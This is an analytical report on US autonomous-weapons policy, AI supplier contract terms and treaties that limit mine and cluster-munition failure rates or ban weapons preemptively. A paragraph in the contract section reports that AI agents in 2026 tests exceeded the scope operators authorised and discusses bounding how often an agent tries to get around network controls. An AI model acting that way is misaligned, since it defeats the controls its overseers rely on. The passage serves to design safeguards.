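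A year later the supplier retrains the software to recognise artillery as well. A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Scharre calls this addition to the 2023 text particularly consequential. Adding artillery changes the targets, so the drone probably needs both reviews again. It is less clear whether retraining it to recognise the same tanks in snow would require them. A working group of officials can advise on that question, but only if the service asks.

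The exemptions also depend more on a weapon's purpose than on its abilities. If the army bought the same drone only to protect uncrewed supply trucks, and an operator could call off its attacks, the drone would need no senior review, even though its software could still mistake an ambulance for an armoured vehicle.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, and the directive doesn't say when a waiver expires. The U.S. Congress now requires notification of these waivers under Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*.

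### What is known about reviews

In 2019, more than six years after the directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to undergo a senior review, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Perhaps the prospect of a demanding review had discouraged the services from proposing weapons that would need one, or perhaps everything they proposed was exempt. Some programmes may also never have considered whether their weapons needed review. Scharre writes that nothing in the buying process required them to, and an expert told Breaking Defense (2023) that it wasn't clear whom to approach.

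The 2023 version specifies where the services should send a request and calls for programmes that claim an exemption to record the decision. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, called the changes "relatively minor". They added little to the limits on weapons, but the instructions for sending requests matter because a review can't prevent anything if nobody knows how to start one.

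The 2019 statement doesn't cover weapons developed since then. Just Security knows of no report that the United States has deployed an offensive fully autonomous weapon, and of no direct official statement that it hasn't. Some projects could eventually produce such a weapon, including Project Whiplash, which is developing armed jet skis.

### The dispute over terms of use

In a January 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. On 9 January Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to let the military put their AI models to "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association.

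The Pentagon wanted to change its contract with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to remove safeguards against using the models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. Anthropic refused, and in February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

American policy doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons, so a supplier that accepts "any lawful use" agrees to let its AI be used in them, provided each weapon passes its reviews. Anthropic's condition was therefore stricter than the government's rules. It also covered a whole category of use, whereas under the directive, officials judge each weapon separately.

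### The June memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It accuses earlier administrations of slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and of making the military dependent on single suppliers. It sets the 90-day deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 and orders a yearly review of the directive. It gives little guidance on what the update should contain, except that the Pentagon should adopt AI deliberately, respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy.

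That policy demands speed, but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action. The memorandum requires testing and gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review. It also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if money is available.

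The memorandum is much stricter on suppliers. Agencies must use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. They must also ensure that no company can make material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year, but must report each exception to two of the President's senior advisers. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

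Senator Ruben Gallego worried that a hurried update would put American troops at risk. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if it shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to use their judgment. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), one of his six questions was whether enemies might cause or exploit accidents with autonomous weapons to make the United States lose its bases and overflight rights abroad. This scenario is unusual because the enemy would be trying to turn an ally against the United States, and the weapon itself might do little damage.

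The deadline for the new directive passed on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign that the Pentagon had issued it, though it could have done so without announcing it. The 2023 text therefore remains the latest public version.

Outside experts have proposed changes to these rules. Just Security has called for the Pentagon to say how tightly an operator must define a specific target group. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. At present, a commander could approve a list of targets drawn up by an AI system, then send semi-autonomous missiles to hit them. The missiles would need no senior review because an operator would have selected every target, even if the operator had spent only ten seconds on each. Reviewing the software as a weapon would deal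 with this, but the Pentagon would have to decide which software counts, since weather forecasts and supply records also affect which targets a commander chooses.

### The Senate's draft

Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027. The draft directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, but it would also turn the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association. A defence secretary could then no longer change that process without Congress.

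The draft also lists features that make human judgment possible:

- operators can supervise the system and can intervene or end its action;
- fail-safe mechanisms let them take manual control;
- the system gives them enough data to monitor it;
- it keeps records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

An inspector can check a weapon for a stop control much more easily than for an appropriate level of human judgment. If the truck's drone hit an ambulance, investigators could also use the records to see which image the software had matched and whether the crew had any warning.

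Some of these features are hard to build. An operator can't stop a drone after the enemy has jammed its radio link, and militaries want autonomous drones partly because of jamming. Designers could make the drone abandon its mission whenever it loses the link, but then the enemy could defeat every drone by jamming it. They could instead let it continue within a small area for a few minutes, so that the weapon still works but with some risk of an unintended engagement. The draft's wording is too general to settle that choice, so somebody would have to make it for each weapon.

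The draft would set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially valuable because they happen more often than accidents and so reveal patterns sooner. However, units may expect punishment for reporting their own mistakes, so the record's usefulness would depend on how commanders treated those who reported.

It would also forbid using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It wouldn't forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed banning in a separate bill. A president could therefore personally decide to use a nuclear weapon while relying on AI for much of the information behind that decision.

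None of this was law in early December, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* indicates that Congress was still working on the act that month. Field (2026) finds in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the House was generally friendlier to industry than the Senate, which at times took a more rigid approach. The draft's safeguards could still be changed or dropped.

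### Fielding while the rules are unsettled

The Pentagon has not waited for either text. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to spread autonomous and robotic systems through the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin work by 1 October 2027, and that if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary." The Army wants autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

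Hegseth wants to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises "and, when possible, combat", according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Combat is the most realistic test available, and Ukraine has shown how quickly forces improve drones when they learn from daily use. But the directive requires the second senior review before fielding, which it defines as operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". The better reading is that attacking a real enemy is operational use, particularly as the same definition includes prototypes, but an official in a hurry might argue that a combat trial is a test and needs no review. An updated directive could clarify this in one sentence.

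The Senate's plan would give a similar command authority over operational tests. That could speed up testing, but it would bring back the conflict of interest that led Congress to create an independent test office in 1983, since the command's success would depend on fielding more of the systems it tested.

A GAO report of 14 October suggests that the Pentagon's AI programmes follow existing rules unevenly. GAO surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in the field. Four said their requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the systems after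 deployment.

Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are across 300, and some were at an early stage. The principles also come from a 2021 memorandum, which GAO's Alissa Czyz said is different from a formal instruction. Directive 3000.09, however, requires both monitoring and responsible AI for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The office that helps programmes understand the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts by February, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. With so few advisers, even willing programme managers may struggle to turn the principles into requirements.

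### The British approach

In November 2024, Britain's defence ministry published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It covers AI throughout defence, including office software and logistics, while the American directive covers only weapons. JSP 936 requires the ministry's organisations to name senior officers responsible for AI, and it applies the ministry's ethical principles throughout a system's life.

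Software that draws up target lists clearly falls under the British rules, whether or not anyone classifies it as part of a weapon. The American directive covers less but is stricter about the weapons it does cover, because three named officials must each agree before work can continue. A country could adopt both the broader British scope and the American approval requirement.

### Contract terms as a safeguard

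A military that rents access to an AI model may have less control over it than over a missile it builds itself, because the company supplying the model may be able to restrict, change or withdraw it. The safety of a weapon that uses the model therefore depends partly on the contract, which has to settle who may limit how the military uses the model, who may inspect it, who may update it and who may switch it off.

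**Limits on use.** The government argues that elected leaders and their commanders answer for the use of force, so a company shouldn't be able to veto a lawful operation. It also fears losing a system in the middle of a war, and the memorandum calls for a supply chain that nobody can cut in a conflict. But a supplier may know better than the buyer where its model fails, and a model can be too unreliable for a use that is lawful in principle. Critics also doubt the government's promises of restraint. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

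A supplier's limits on how the military uses its AI are a weak long-term safeguard. The military can buy from a competitor, and the supplier can drop the limits when its owners or finances change. A public rule on autonomous weapons would apply to every supplier, and voters could hold someone responsible for it. Until there is one, a supplier's refusal at least makes officials explain why they want the restricted use.

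In August the Pentagon approved new rules for programmers who use AI to write software, and similar terms would suit AI inside weapons. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that approved AI services must let designated officials audit and monitor their use, and must guarantee that they won't use government data to train outside models. A person must approve any AI-written change to safety-critical functions, and programmes must record which models and versions they used. For weapons, inspectors would also need test results, known faults and a description of the training data, because access to a model wouldn't by itself let them understand its reasoning.

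**Updates.** The memorandum's ban on unapproved changes improves safety by stopping a supplier from suddenly altering a tested model. So that troops don't wait long for urgent repairs, a contract could allow a fast route for such repairs, with a fixed set of safety tests before release and a way to return to the previous version.

If a company can disable a model remotely, an enemy who breaks into the company may be able to do the same, so the government has good reason to object to a supplier's off switch. The memorandum doesn't make clear whether a company may keep one with the government's consent, because its phrase about government knowledge and approval may apply only to modifications. Under either reading, the memorandum requires controllable systems, so agencies that remove the supplier's switch should make sure that commanders have a working one of their own.

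Taking away the supplier's power to switch off a model also removes a possible source of warnings. A company with many customers may discover a fault before the military does. A contract could require the company to report the fault within a day. It could also name an officer with authority to suspend the model and set a deadline for that officer's decision. But under the threat of losing its contracts, a company that delays a delivery because it doubts its model is safe might worry that officials will see a pattern of obstruction. A clause protecting good-faith safety warnings would place little burden on the government.

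In tests in 2026, AI agents went beyond the scope their operators had authorised, so buyers now have to write contracts that guard against this too. For an agent that helps to plan strikes, a contract could list the systems it may contact and require separate network controls to block all others, so that the limit doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. The contract could also limit how often the agent tries to get around these controls. To support a claim of no more than one attempt in 1,000 missions, testers would need to run about 3,000 missions without an attempt, each giving the agent some reason and opportunity to try. They would have to start again after any update that materially changed the model.

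## Treaties that set technical limits on failure

A contract can limit how often a weapon may fail, but it binds only the buyer and the supplier. A few treaties put such limits into international law, so every state that joins has to buy weapons that meet them. These treaties cover sea mines, land mines and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. Rules about how a weapon is built have proved much easier to check than rules about how often it may fail.

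### Sea mines and torpedoes

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines broke loose, drifted into shipping lanes and went on sinking neutral ships after the fighting ended. Governments met at The Hague in 1907 and could not agree to ban such mines, so they agreed on how navies had to build them. Under Hague Convention VIII, whose text the US State Department reprints:

- a mine that floats freely must become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it;
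- an anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose;
- a torpedo must become harmless if it misses.

Designers can fit an anchored mine with a switch that the pull of the mooring cable holds closed. If the cable breaks, a spring opens the switch and the mine can no longer fire.

The convention had several loopholes. It forbade navies to lay mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships, so a navy could lay them there by claiming that it also hoped to hit warships. States whose mines did not meet the design rules promised to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The convention also applied only if every state fighting in the war had joined it. Bulgaria signed but did not ratify it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, and its entry into the First World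 War was enough to release the other states from the convention.

A legal history, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907, including both world wars. The convention also covers only contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. In 1939 Germany began laying magnetic mines, which detect a steel hull passing nearby. Magnetic mines are still in use. Fletcher (2026), in *US blows up Iranian drone in struggle against magnetic mines*, reports that American forces were struggling to clear some from the Strait of Hormuz in November 2026.

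The legal history nevertheless concludes that the convention influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through their general practice. It is hard to say how many ships the design rules saved, because even without a treaty, navies had a reason to make drifting mines harmless: the mines could sink their own ships.

### Land mines that stop working

The next detailed design rules came from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, whose protocols each restrict a type of weapon and whose parties decide by consensus. In 1996, a year after banning blinding lasers, the parties set numerical limits on land mines. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) requires two devices in any antipersonnel mine that troops scatter from aircraft or fire from artillery. One is a self-destruction mechanism that blows up the mine after a set time. The other is a self-deactivation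 feature that makes the mine unable to fire once an essential part, such as a battery, has run out.

At most 10 percent of the activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. The two limits together determine how good the back-up must be:

chance that a mine still works = chance that self-destruction fails × chance that the battery then lasts too long

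0.001 = 0.10 × 0.01

If an army scatters 10,000 mines that just meet the limits, 1,000 will fail to self-destruct within 30 days and ten will still work after 120. The back-up therefore has to be ten times as reliable as the main device. This is less demanding than it sounds because the back-up relies on a battery going flat, which happens by itself, while self-destruction needs a working clock, firing circuit and detonator.

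Multiplying the two failure rates gives the wrong result if the same fault affects both devices. Suppose that in 5 percent of the mines that fail to self-destruct, the clock has stopped, and that the clock was also meant to drain the battery. Those batteries will last well past 120 days. Of the 1,000 remaining mines, 50 will still work for this reason and about ten more because their two devices failed independently, for a total of about 60, six times the limit. Other shared faults are harmless. For example, a battery that dies on the first day prevents self-destruction but also leaves the mine unable to fire. Whoever checks the design therefore has to find out what causes the failures as well as how many there are.

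A mine with a flat battery still contains its explosive, and deminers can't tell by looking that it no longer works. Even a mine that meets both limits is fully dangerous until its timer runs out.

The protocol has wide exceptions. Soldiers may lay antipersonnel mines by hand without either device if they mark, fence and guard the area and clear it before leaving. If the enemy drives them out, these requirements lapse, but the mines stay live. States could postpone the limits for up to nine years for mines they already owned. Belarus chose to do so in 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. Anti-vehicle mines need self-destruction or a similar mechanism only if troops deliver them remotely, and then only "to the extent feasible", with no required success rate. Talks on stricter rules for these mines ended in 2006 without a new protocol. According to a United Nations paper from those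 talks, the most disputed points were how detectable the mines had to be and how long they could stay active.

The 2026 war in Iran shows how much the exception for anti-vehicle mines leaves out. In March, photographs from a village near Shiraz showed what experts identified as anti-tank mines from Gator, an American air-dropped system. One man reportedly died after picking up a mine near his car, according to Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'*. The United States had not confirmed using them. Gator mines have self-destruct timers, but these don't always work, according to Rambler's *Запрещенное оружие*, a Russian account of a New York Times report. It also says American aircraft dropped about 116,000 Gator mines in the 1991 Gulf War. Even if all of them had met the later antipersonnel limits, up to 11,600 could have remained after 30 days, and up to 116 could still have worked after 120.

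Nobody inspects the mines to see whether they comply. Parties meet once a year and report what they have done to satisfy the technical requirements. The protocol doesn't specify how to test a mine or on what kind of ground. It requires only that states design and build their mines to meet the two percentages, so a government whose mines fail too often in the field can reply that the design was sound.

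### The best bomblet on the market

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs called bomblets. Bomblets that fail to explode, called duds, can kill people years later. In 2007 more than 90 states were discussing a treaty on cluster munitions, and some proposed to ban only those whose bomblets lacked a self-destruct device or failed more than 1 percent of the time. Supporters pointed to the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct device and a claimed failure rate below 1 percent. When British artillery fired more than 100,000 M85s in Iraq in 2003, commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74 percent.

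In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) checked the claim in southern Lebanon, where Israel had fired the bomblet in 2006. Israel hadn't released its firing records, so the researchers used the empty casings and other parts on the ground to work out how many shells had opened over each site. A clearance team then searched the surface and the top 20 centimetres of soil. Three sites gave firm results: at least 19 duds from at most 196 bomblets, 17 from 147, and six from 49. The failure rates ranged from 9.6 to 12.2 percent, about ten times the claimed rate.

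Clearance teams had reported these sites because they had duds, so the sites were not a random sample. That could push the average up, but it can't plausibly explain a tenfold difference. If each bomblet independently had a 1 percent chance of failing, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds out of 49. The researchers also left out shells that had failed to open properly, which lowered their estimate. At the third site, including those shells would have doubled the rate to 25 percent. Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, clears mines and opposes cluster munitions, but one of the three researchers was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and the Norwegian army owned the same bomblet.

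The M85's self-destruct device shares parts with the mechanism it is meant to back up. As the bomblet falls, its spin moves a slide into place and arms it. On landing, a striker is meant to hit the detonator. If that fails, a slow-burning fuse, lit while the bomblet was arming, is meant to set off the same detonator a few seconds later. A damaged slide or a faulty detonator therefore disables both methods. About half of the duds in Lebanon that had been delivered normally were fully armed, so both methods had failed. Most of the others had not armed far enough for either method to work.

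Tests missed much of this because they took place on hard, flat ground. In 2006 Norway fired 9,408 of the bomblets onto gravel and counted 104 duds, or 1.11 percent. The impact fuze worked so well on gravel that only 35 self-destruct devices had to operate, and nine of those failed. Without any self-destruct devices, the dud rate would have been 1.38 percent. On mud or in thick vegetation, many more bomblets would have depended on their self-destruct devices.

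The failure rate also depended on how much propellant the gun used. It was 0.92 percent with less propellant and 1.47 percent with more, which made the shells spin faster. A government could therefore meet a 1 percent limit by testing only at the lower setting. Averaging different sets of data can also lower the reported rate. Britain's defence ministry combined a test result of 2.3 percent with factory data showing 0.74 percent and reported an overall rate of 1.9 percent.

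Some makers instead reported a "hazardous dud rate", which leaves out duds that never armed. For the M85, this rate was 0.06 percent. Norwegian scientists put such unarmed duds in a cement mixer for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling, and 19 percent of the M85s exploded.

### Duds from one salvo

Even if the failure rate really is 1 percent, cluster munitions can leave many duds. A full load for one type of rocket launcher is 12 rockets with 644 bomblets each, or 7,728 bomblets. At 1 percent, one salvo leaves about 77 duds. At 16 percent, a rate often quoted for the older American bomblets in these rockets, it leaves about 1,240. During its 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006, Israel fired around four million bomblets of all types into Lebanon. A 1 percent failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds, but the UN-backed clearance centre there thought the real rate was nearer 25 percent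 and the total perhaps a million.

### Design features instead of a failure rate

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in Dublin in May 2008, contains no maximum failure rate. It bans cluster munitions, but its definition leaves out a weapon that meets all five of these conditions:

1. it contains fewer than ten bomblets;
2. each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms;
3. each can detect and attack a single target;
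4. each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism;
5. each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

An M85 bomblet weighs about 300 grams and comes 49 to a shell, so it fails the treaty's limits on weight and number. An inspector can check both with one captured weapon and a set of scales. These limits also restrict the harm if the electronics don't work, because a shell with nine bomblets can't leave more than nine duds.

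The United States did not join the convention and instead set a percentage limit in 2008. After 2018, its forces were to use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded across the full range of conditions in which it intended to use them. This standard was more realistic than one based on a test range, but it counted only failures "after arming". In the Norwegian trial, only nine of the 104 duds had armed, so the M85's failure rate under the policy would have been about 0.1 percent.

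The policy never took full effect. In November 2017, with too few replacements available, the Pentagon cancelled the deadline and let commanders keep using the old stock. New purchases still had to meet the 1 percent limit or have other advanced safety features. The limit was not in a treaty or a permanent law, so the Pentagon could undo it with a memorandum.

In Norway, by contrast, a limit on duds changed policy because the government tested its own stockpile and published an unwelcome result. In 2004 the government announced that it would accept no more than 1 percent duds in any climate or terrain. Tests for the British army on the Norwegian range then produced the 2.3 percent result, and Norway's own stock did little better, at 2.04 percent. The defence minister ordered the larger trial of 2006, published the result and extended a freeze on using the weapons, which made up 40 percent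 of the country's artillery ammunition.

### Why states are leaving the bans

Many governments thought the 1996 limits on mines were too weak, and the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits all antipersonnel mines, however reliably they self-destruct. It doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines. Reported casualties from mines fell from about 25,000 a year in 1999 to 3,300 in 2013, then rose to 5,700 in 2023, according to Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) gives at least 6,929 for 2025. The treaty probably contributed to the fall, but so did clearance work and the end of several wars. Much of the recent harm has occurred where the treaty doesn't apply, including in Myanmar, which never joined and had the most casualties in 2025.

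Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty in 2025 and 2026, the first withdrawals in its history. All five cited the threat from Russia, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Observador's *Zelensky assina decreto para retirar Kiev de convenção antiminas* (2025) reports the argument that the ban restricted their defences at a time of great instability. Poland's prime minister wants to be able to mine the eastern border quickly if necessary (Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa*). Poland plans to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, and production could start at the end of 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

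A state at peace can leave the Mine Ban Treaty in six months, but a state at war has to wait until the war ends, so a government that fears war has a reason to leave early. Ukraine tried to get around this rule in July 2025 by announcing that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty, since Russia had never accepted the same restriction and was using mines on a huge scale. Human Rights Watch says that the treaty allows no suspension and still binds Ukraine, which has since made and used new mines, some dropped by drones.

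Lebanon, by contrast, joined the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 May 2026, in the middle of a war, after staying out for years because of its security situation. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that more than 15 square kilometres of the country still contained mines at the end of 2024.

Lithuania also left the cluster munitions convention. In its notice of withdrawal in September 2024, it claimed "significant advancements" in the technology since 2008, including better self-destruct mechanisms. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which accompanied a new release of the M85 study, replied that no cluster munition on the market or in development changed the study's main conclusions. The charity is clearly not neutral, but the burden of proof is on those who claim the technology has improved, and the M85 also seemed very reliable until its duds were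 counted in the field. The security argument for withdrawal is more serious, because a government can accept that cluster munitions leave duds and still think them better than losing a war. The charity argues, however, that guided shells and other modern weapons could do the same job.

The five states that left the mine ban are still parties to the 1996 protocol. If Poland scatters its new mines remotely, or lays them outside fenced and guarded areas, they must meet the limits of 10 percent and one in 1,000. With 15 million mines, the one-in-1,000 limit would allow 15,000 to still work after 120 days.

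### When a technical limit is better than a ban

The strongest reason to prefer a limit to a ban is that it can bind more of the largest armies. China, India, Russia and the United States all refused the mine ban but joined the amended protocol. A moderate rule that binds these countries may prevent more harm than a strict one that binds mostly states with few mines. It may also survive a crisis better, as it has for the five states on or near Russia's border. But joining doesn't guarantee compliance. Russia is a party to the protocol, and Ukraine has seen the most extensive use of mines in decades.

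A limit on failure also suits a weapon whose main harm comes from malfunction, such as a sea mine that drifts away, but it does little to reduce harm from a weapon that works as intended. Bomblets are a hard case because users scatter so many that malfunctions are routine even when the failure rate is low.

Enforcement depends on how much evidence somebody needs to show a breach:

| Rule | What a checker needs | What a breach looks like |
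|---|---|---|
| No antipersonnel mines | One mine and proof of who laid it | A newly laid mine |
| Antipersonnel mines must give a detector as strong a signal as 8 grams of iron | One captured mine and a detector | A weaker signal, or none |
| Fewer than ten bomblets, each over four kilograms | One munition and a set of scales | Too many bomblets, or bomblets that are too light |
| At most 10 percent of mines may fail to self-destruct in 30 days | The number laid, the date and a thorough search | A count of remaining mines above 10 percent |

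The first three rules leave less room for dispute. To prove a breach of a percentage limit, investigators need records that only the mines' user has. The 1996 protocol does require armies to record how many mines they scatter, when, and how long the timers run, and to share this information after the fighting. It also requires newer mines to be marked with their country of origin and production date. With honest records, deminers could work out whether a type of mine met its limit, but by then civilians would already have been living among the mines that had failed to self-destruct.

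Negotiators who can agree only on a maximum failure rate could make that limit much harder to evade by also agreeing on the test. An outside laboratory could pick 10,000 bomblets at random from the stockpile and fire them with the strongest propellant onto both soft and hard ground. By the statistics behind the 3/n rule, it could claim a failure rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence only if it found at most 83 duds, including unarmed ones. This trial would be expensive, and collecting duds from mud and undergrowth would be dangerous. If a state can't afford to show that its weapon meets a limit, it is better to regulate the weapon's design or ban it.

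## Treaties that ban a weapon before it is widely used

A preventive ban prohibits a weapon by treaty before armies have widely used it. At that stage no army depends on the weapon and few companies earn money from it, so it is easier to give up. But the drafters have to describe a weapon that may exist only as a prototype or an idea.

They have four main choices. They can forbid states to use the weapon, or also to make, own or sell it. They can define it as a device, by its purpose or by its effects. They can make the ban permanent or let it expire. And they can include verification, the means by which treaty parties check one another's compliance, or do without it. Past treaties have combined these choices in different ways:

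| Treaty | What it forbids | How it defines the target | Term | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon declaration, 1899 | Use | By device | Five years | None |
| Gas shell declaration, 1899 | Use | By device and "sole purpose" | No fixed end | None |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Testing | By where the explosion happens | Permanent | Each state's own instruments |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Developing, testing or deploying most missile defences | By function, with a list of devices | Permanent | Each state's own satellites |
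| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Development and possession | By purpose | Permanent | Complaints to the UN Security Council |
| Environmental modification convention, 1977 | Hostile use | By effect | Permanent | Complaints to the UN Security Council |
| Blinding lasers protocol, 1995 | Use and transfer | By device and purpose | Permanent | None |

### Balloons and gas shells

In December 1898, Russia proposed a ban on attacks from balloons. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, a page on a Swedish legal website, explains that armies had already used balloons on a small scale and that people were speculating about aircraft. At the Hague peace conference the next year, delegates at first leaned towards a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American delegate, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that nobody could aim a bomb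 from the balloons of the day, but that better balloons might strike accurately and so shorten wars.

The declaration, which the ICRC reprints as *Declaration (IV,1)*, also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", a phrase broad enough to include the aeroplane, which first flew in 1903. But the ban applied only in wars between states that had accepted it, and it expired in 1905, before any air war had tested it.

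In 1907, governments renewed the declaration until the end of a third peace conference. By then aircraft had improved and the great powers had become more hesitant about it, according to lagen.nu. France and Germany did not join. The third conference never met, so the declaration is formally still in force, although no air force observes it.

The fixed term let governments reconsider the ban, as Crozier wanted, but they did so just as the weapon was becoming useful. An expiry date makes sense if the weapon is likely to prove harmless or unimportant, but if it is likely to become more useful, the ban will come up for renewal when states are least willing to renew it.

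A narrower rule of 1907 forbade attacks on "undefended" towns by any means. When Germany bombed Warsaw in 1939, it argued that the city was defended. Britain and Germany for a time tried to attack only military targets in each other's territory, but this depended on crews finding the right place in the dark. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study for CNAS, describes how the restraint collapsed after several German bombers got lost on the night of 24 August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides were soon attacking cities deliberately.

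The 1899 declaration on gas failed sooner. It banned projectiles that had "for their sole purpose" the spreading of asphyxiating or harmful gases, in the translation in Chest of Books' *Declarations Of The Peace Conference At The Hague*. In October 1914 Germany fired 3,000 shells containing a chemical irritant at Neuve-Chapelle in France. The shells also contained shrapnel, so Germany could argue that gas was not their sole purpose. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of it towards the French and British lines. When France and Britain protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles.

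Scharre and Lamberth consider that reply technically correct but contrary to the spirit of the ban. Germany had also already fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian troops that January. Better wording probably wouldn't have kept gas out of the war, because both sides were soon firing gas shells that the declaration plainly forbade. Germany used the loophole as an excuse for using gas to break the stalemate in the trenches.

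The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by banning the use of poison gas however an army delivered it. All the major powers had gas in the Second World War but hardly used it on the battlefield. The economist Thomas Schelling thought the simplicity of "no gas" helped, because enemies could understand it without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about where and how much. Fear of retaliation seems to have mattered more than the treaty, since Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Germany murdered people with it in the Holocaust. Generals also knew by 1939, as they had not in 1915, that gas was unlikely to win a war.

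### Lasers designed to blind

Armies use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, which can accidentally injure eyes. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), written by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the later negotiations.

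The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to find out whether blinding laser weapons were feasible and what they would do to people. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. The experts disagreed about whether the existing rule against unnecessary suffering already covered blinding, but the great majority wanted a specific rule. The ICRC then campaigned for one with doctors, veterans and organisations for the blind. The cover of its 1994 brochure showed a photograph of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

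The opportunity came when governments called a conference to revise the CCW's rules on land mines. Sweden pressed hard to put other weapons on the agenda. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, the United States was the only country to oppose any protocol on lasers. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes the US delegate, Michael Matheson, as saying "we do not believe that such a protocol is advisable."

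Two products then made the threat look real. That spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, claiming in a leaflet that it could injure or dizzy the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle. It was officially meant to find and jam optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Pentagon in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and would support a treaty against them.

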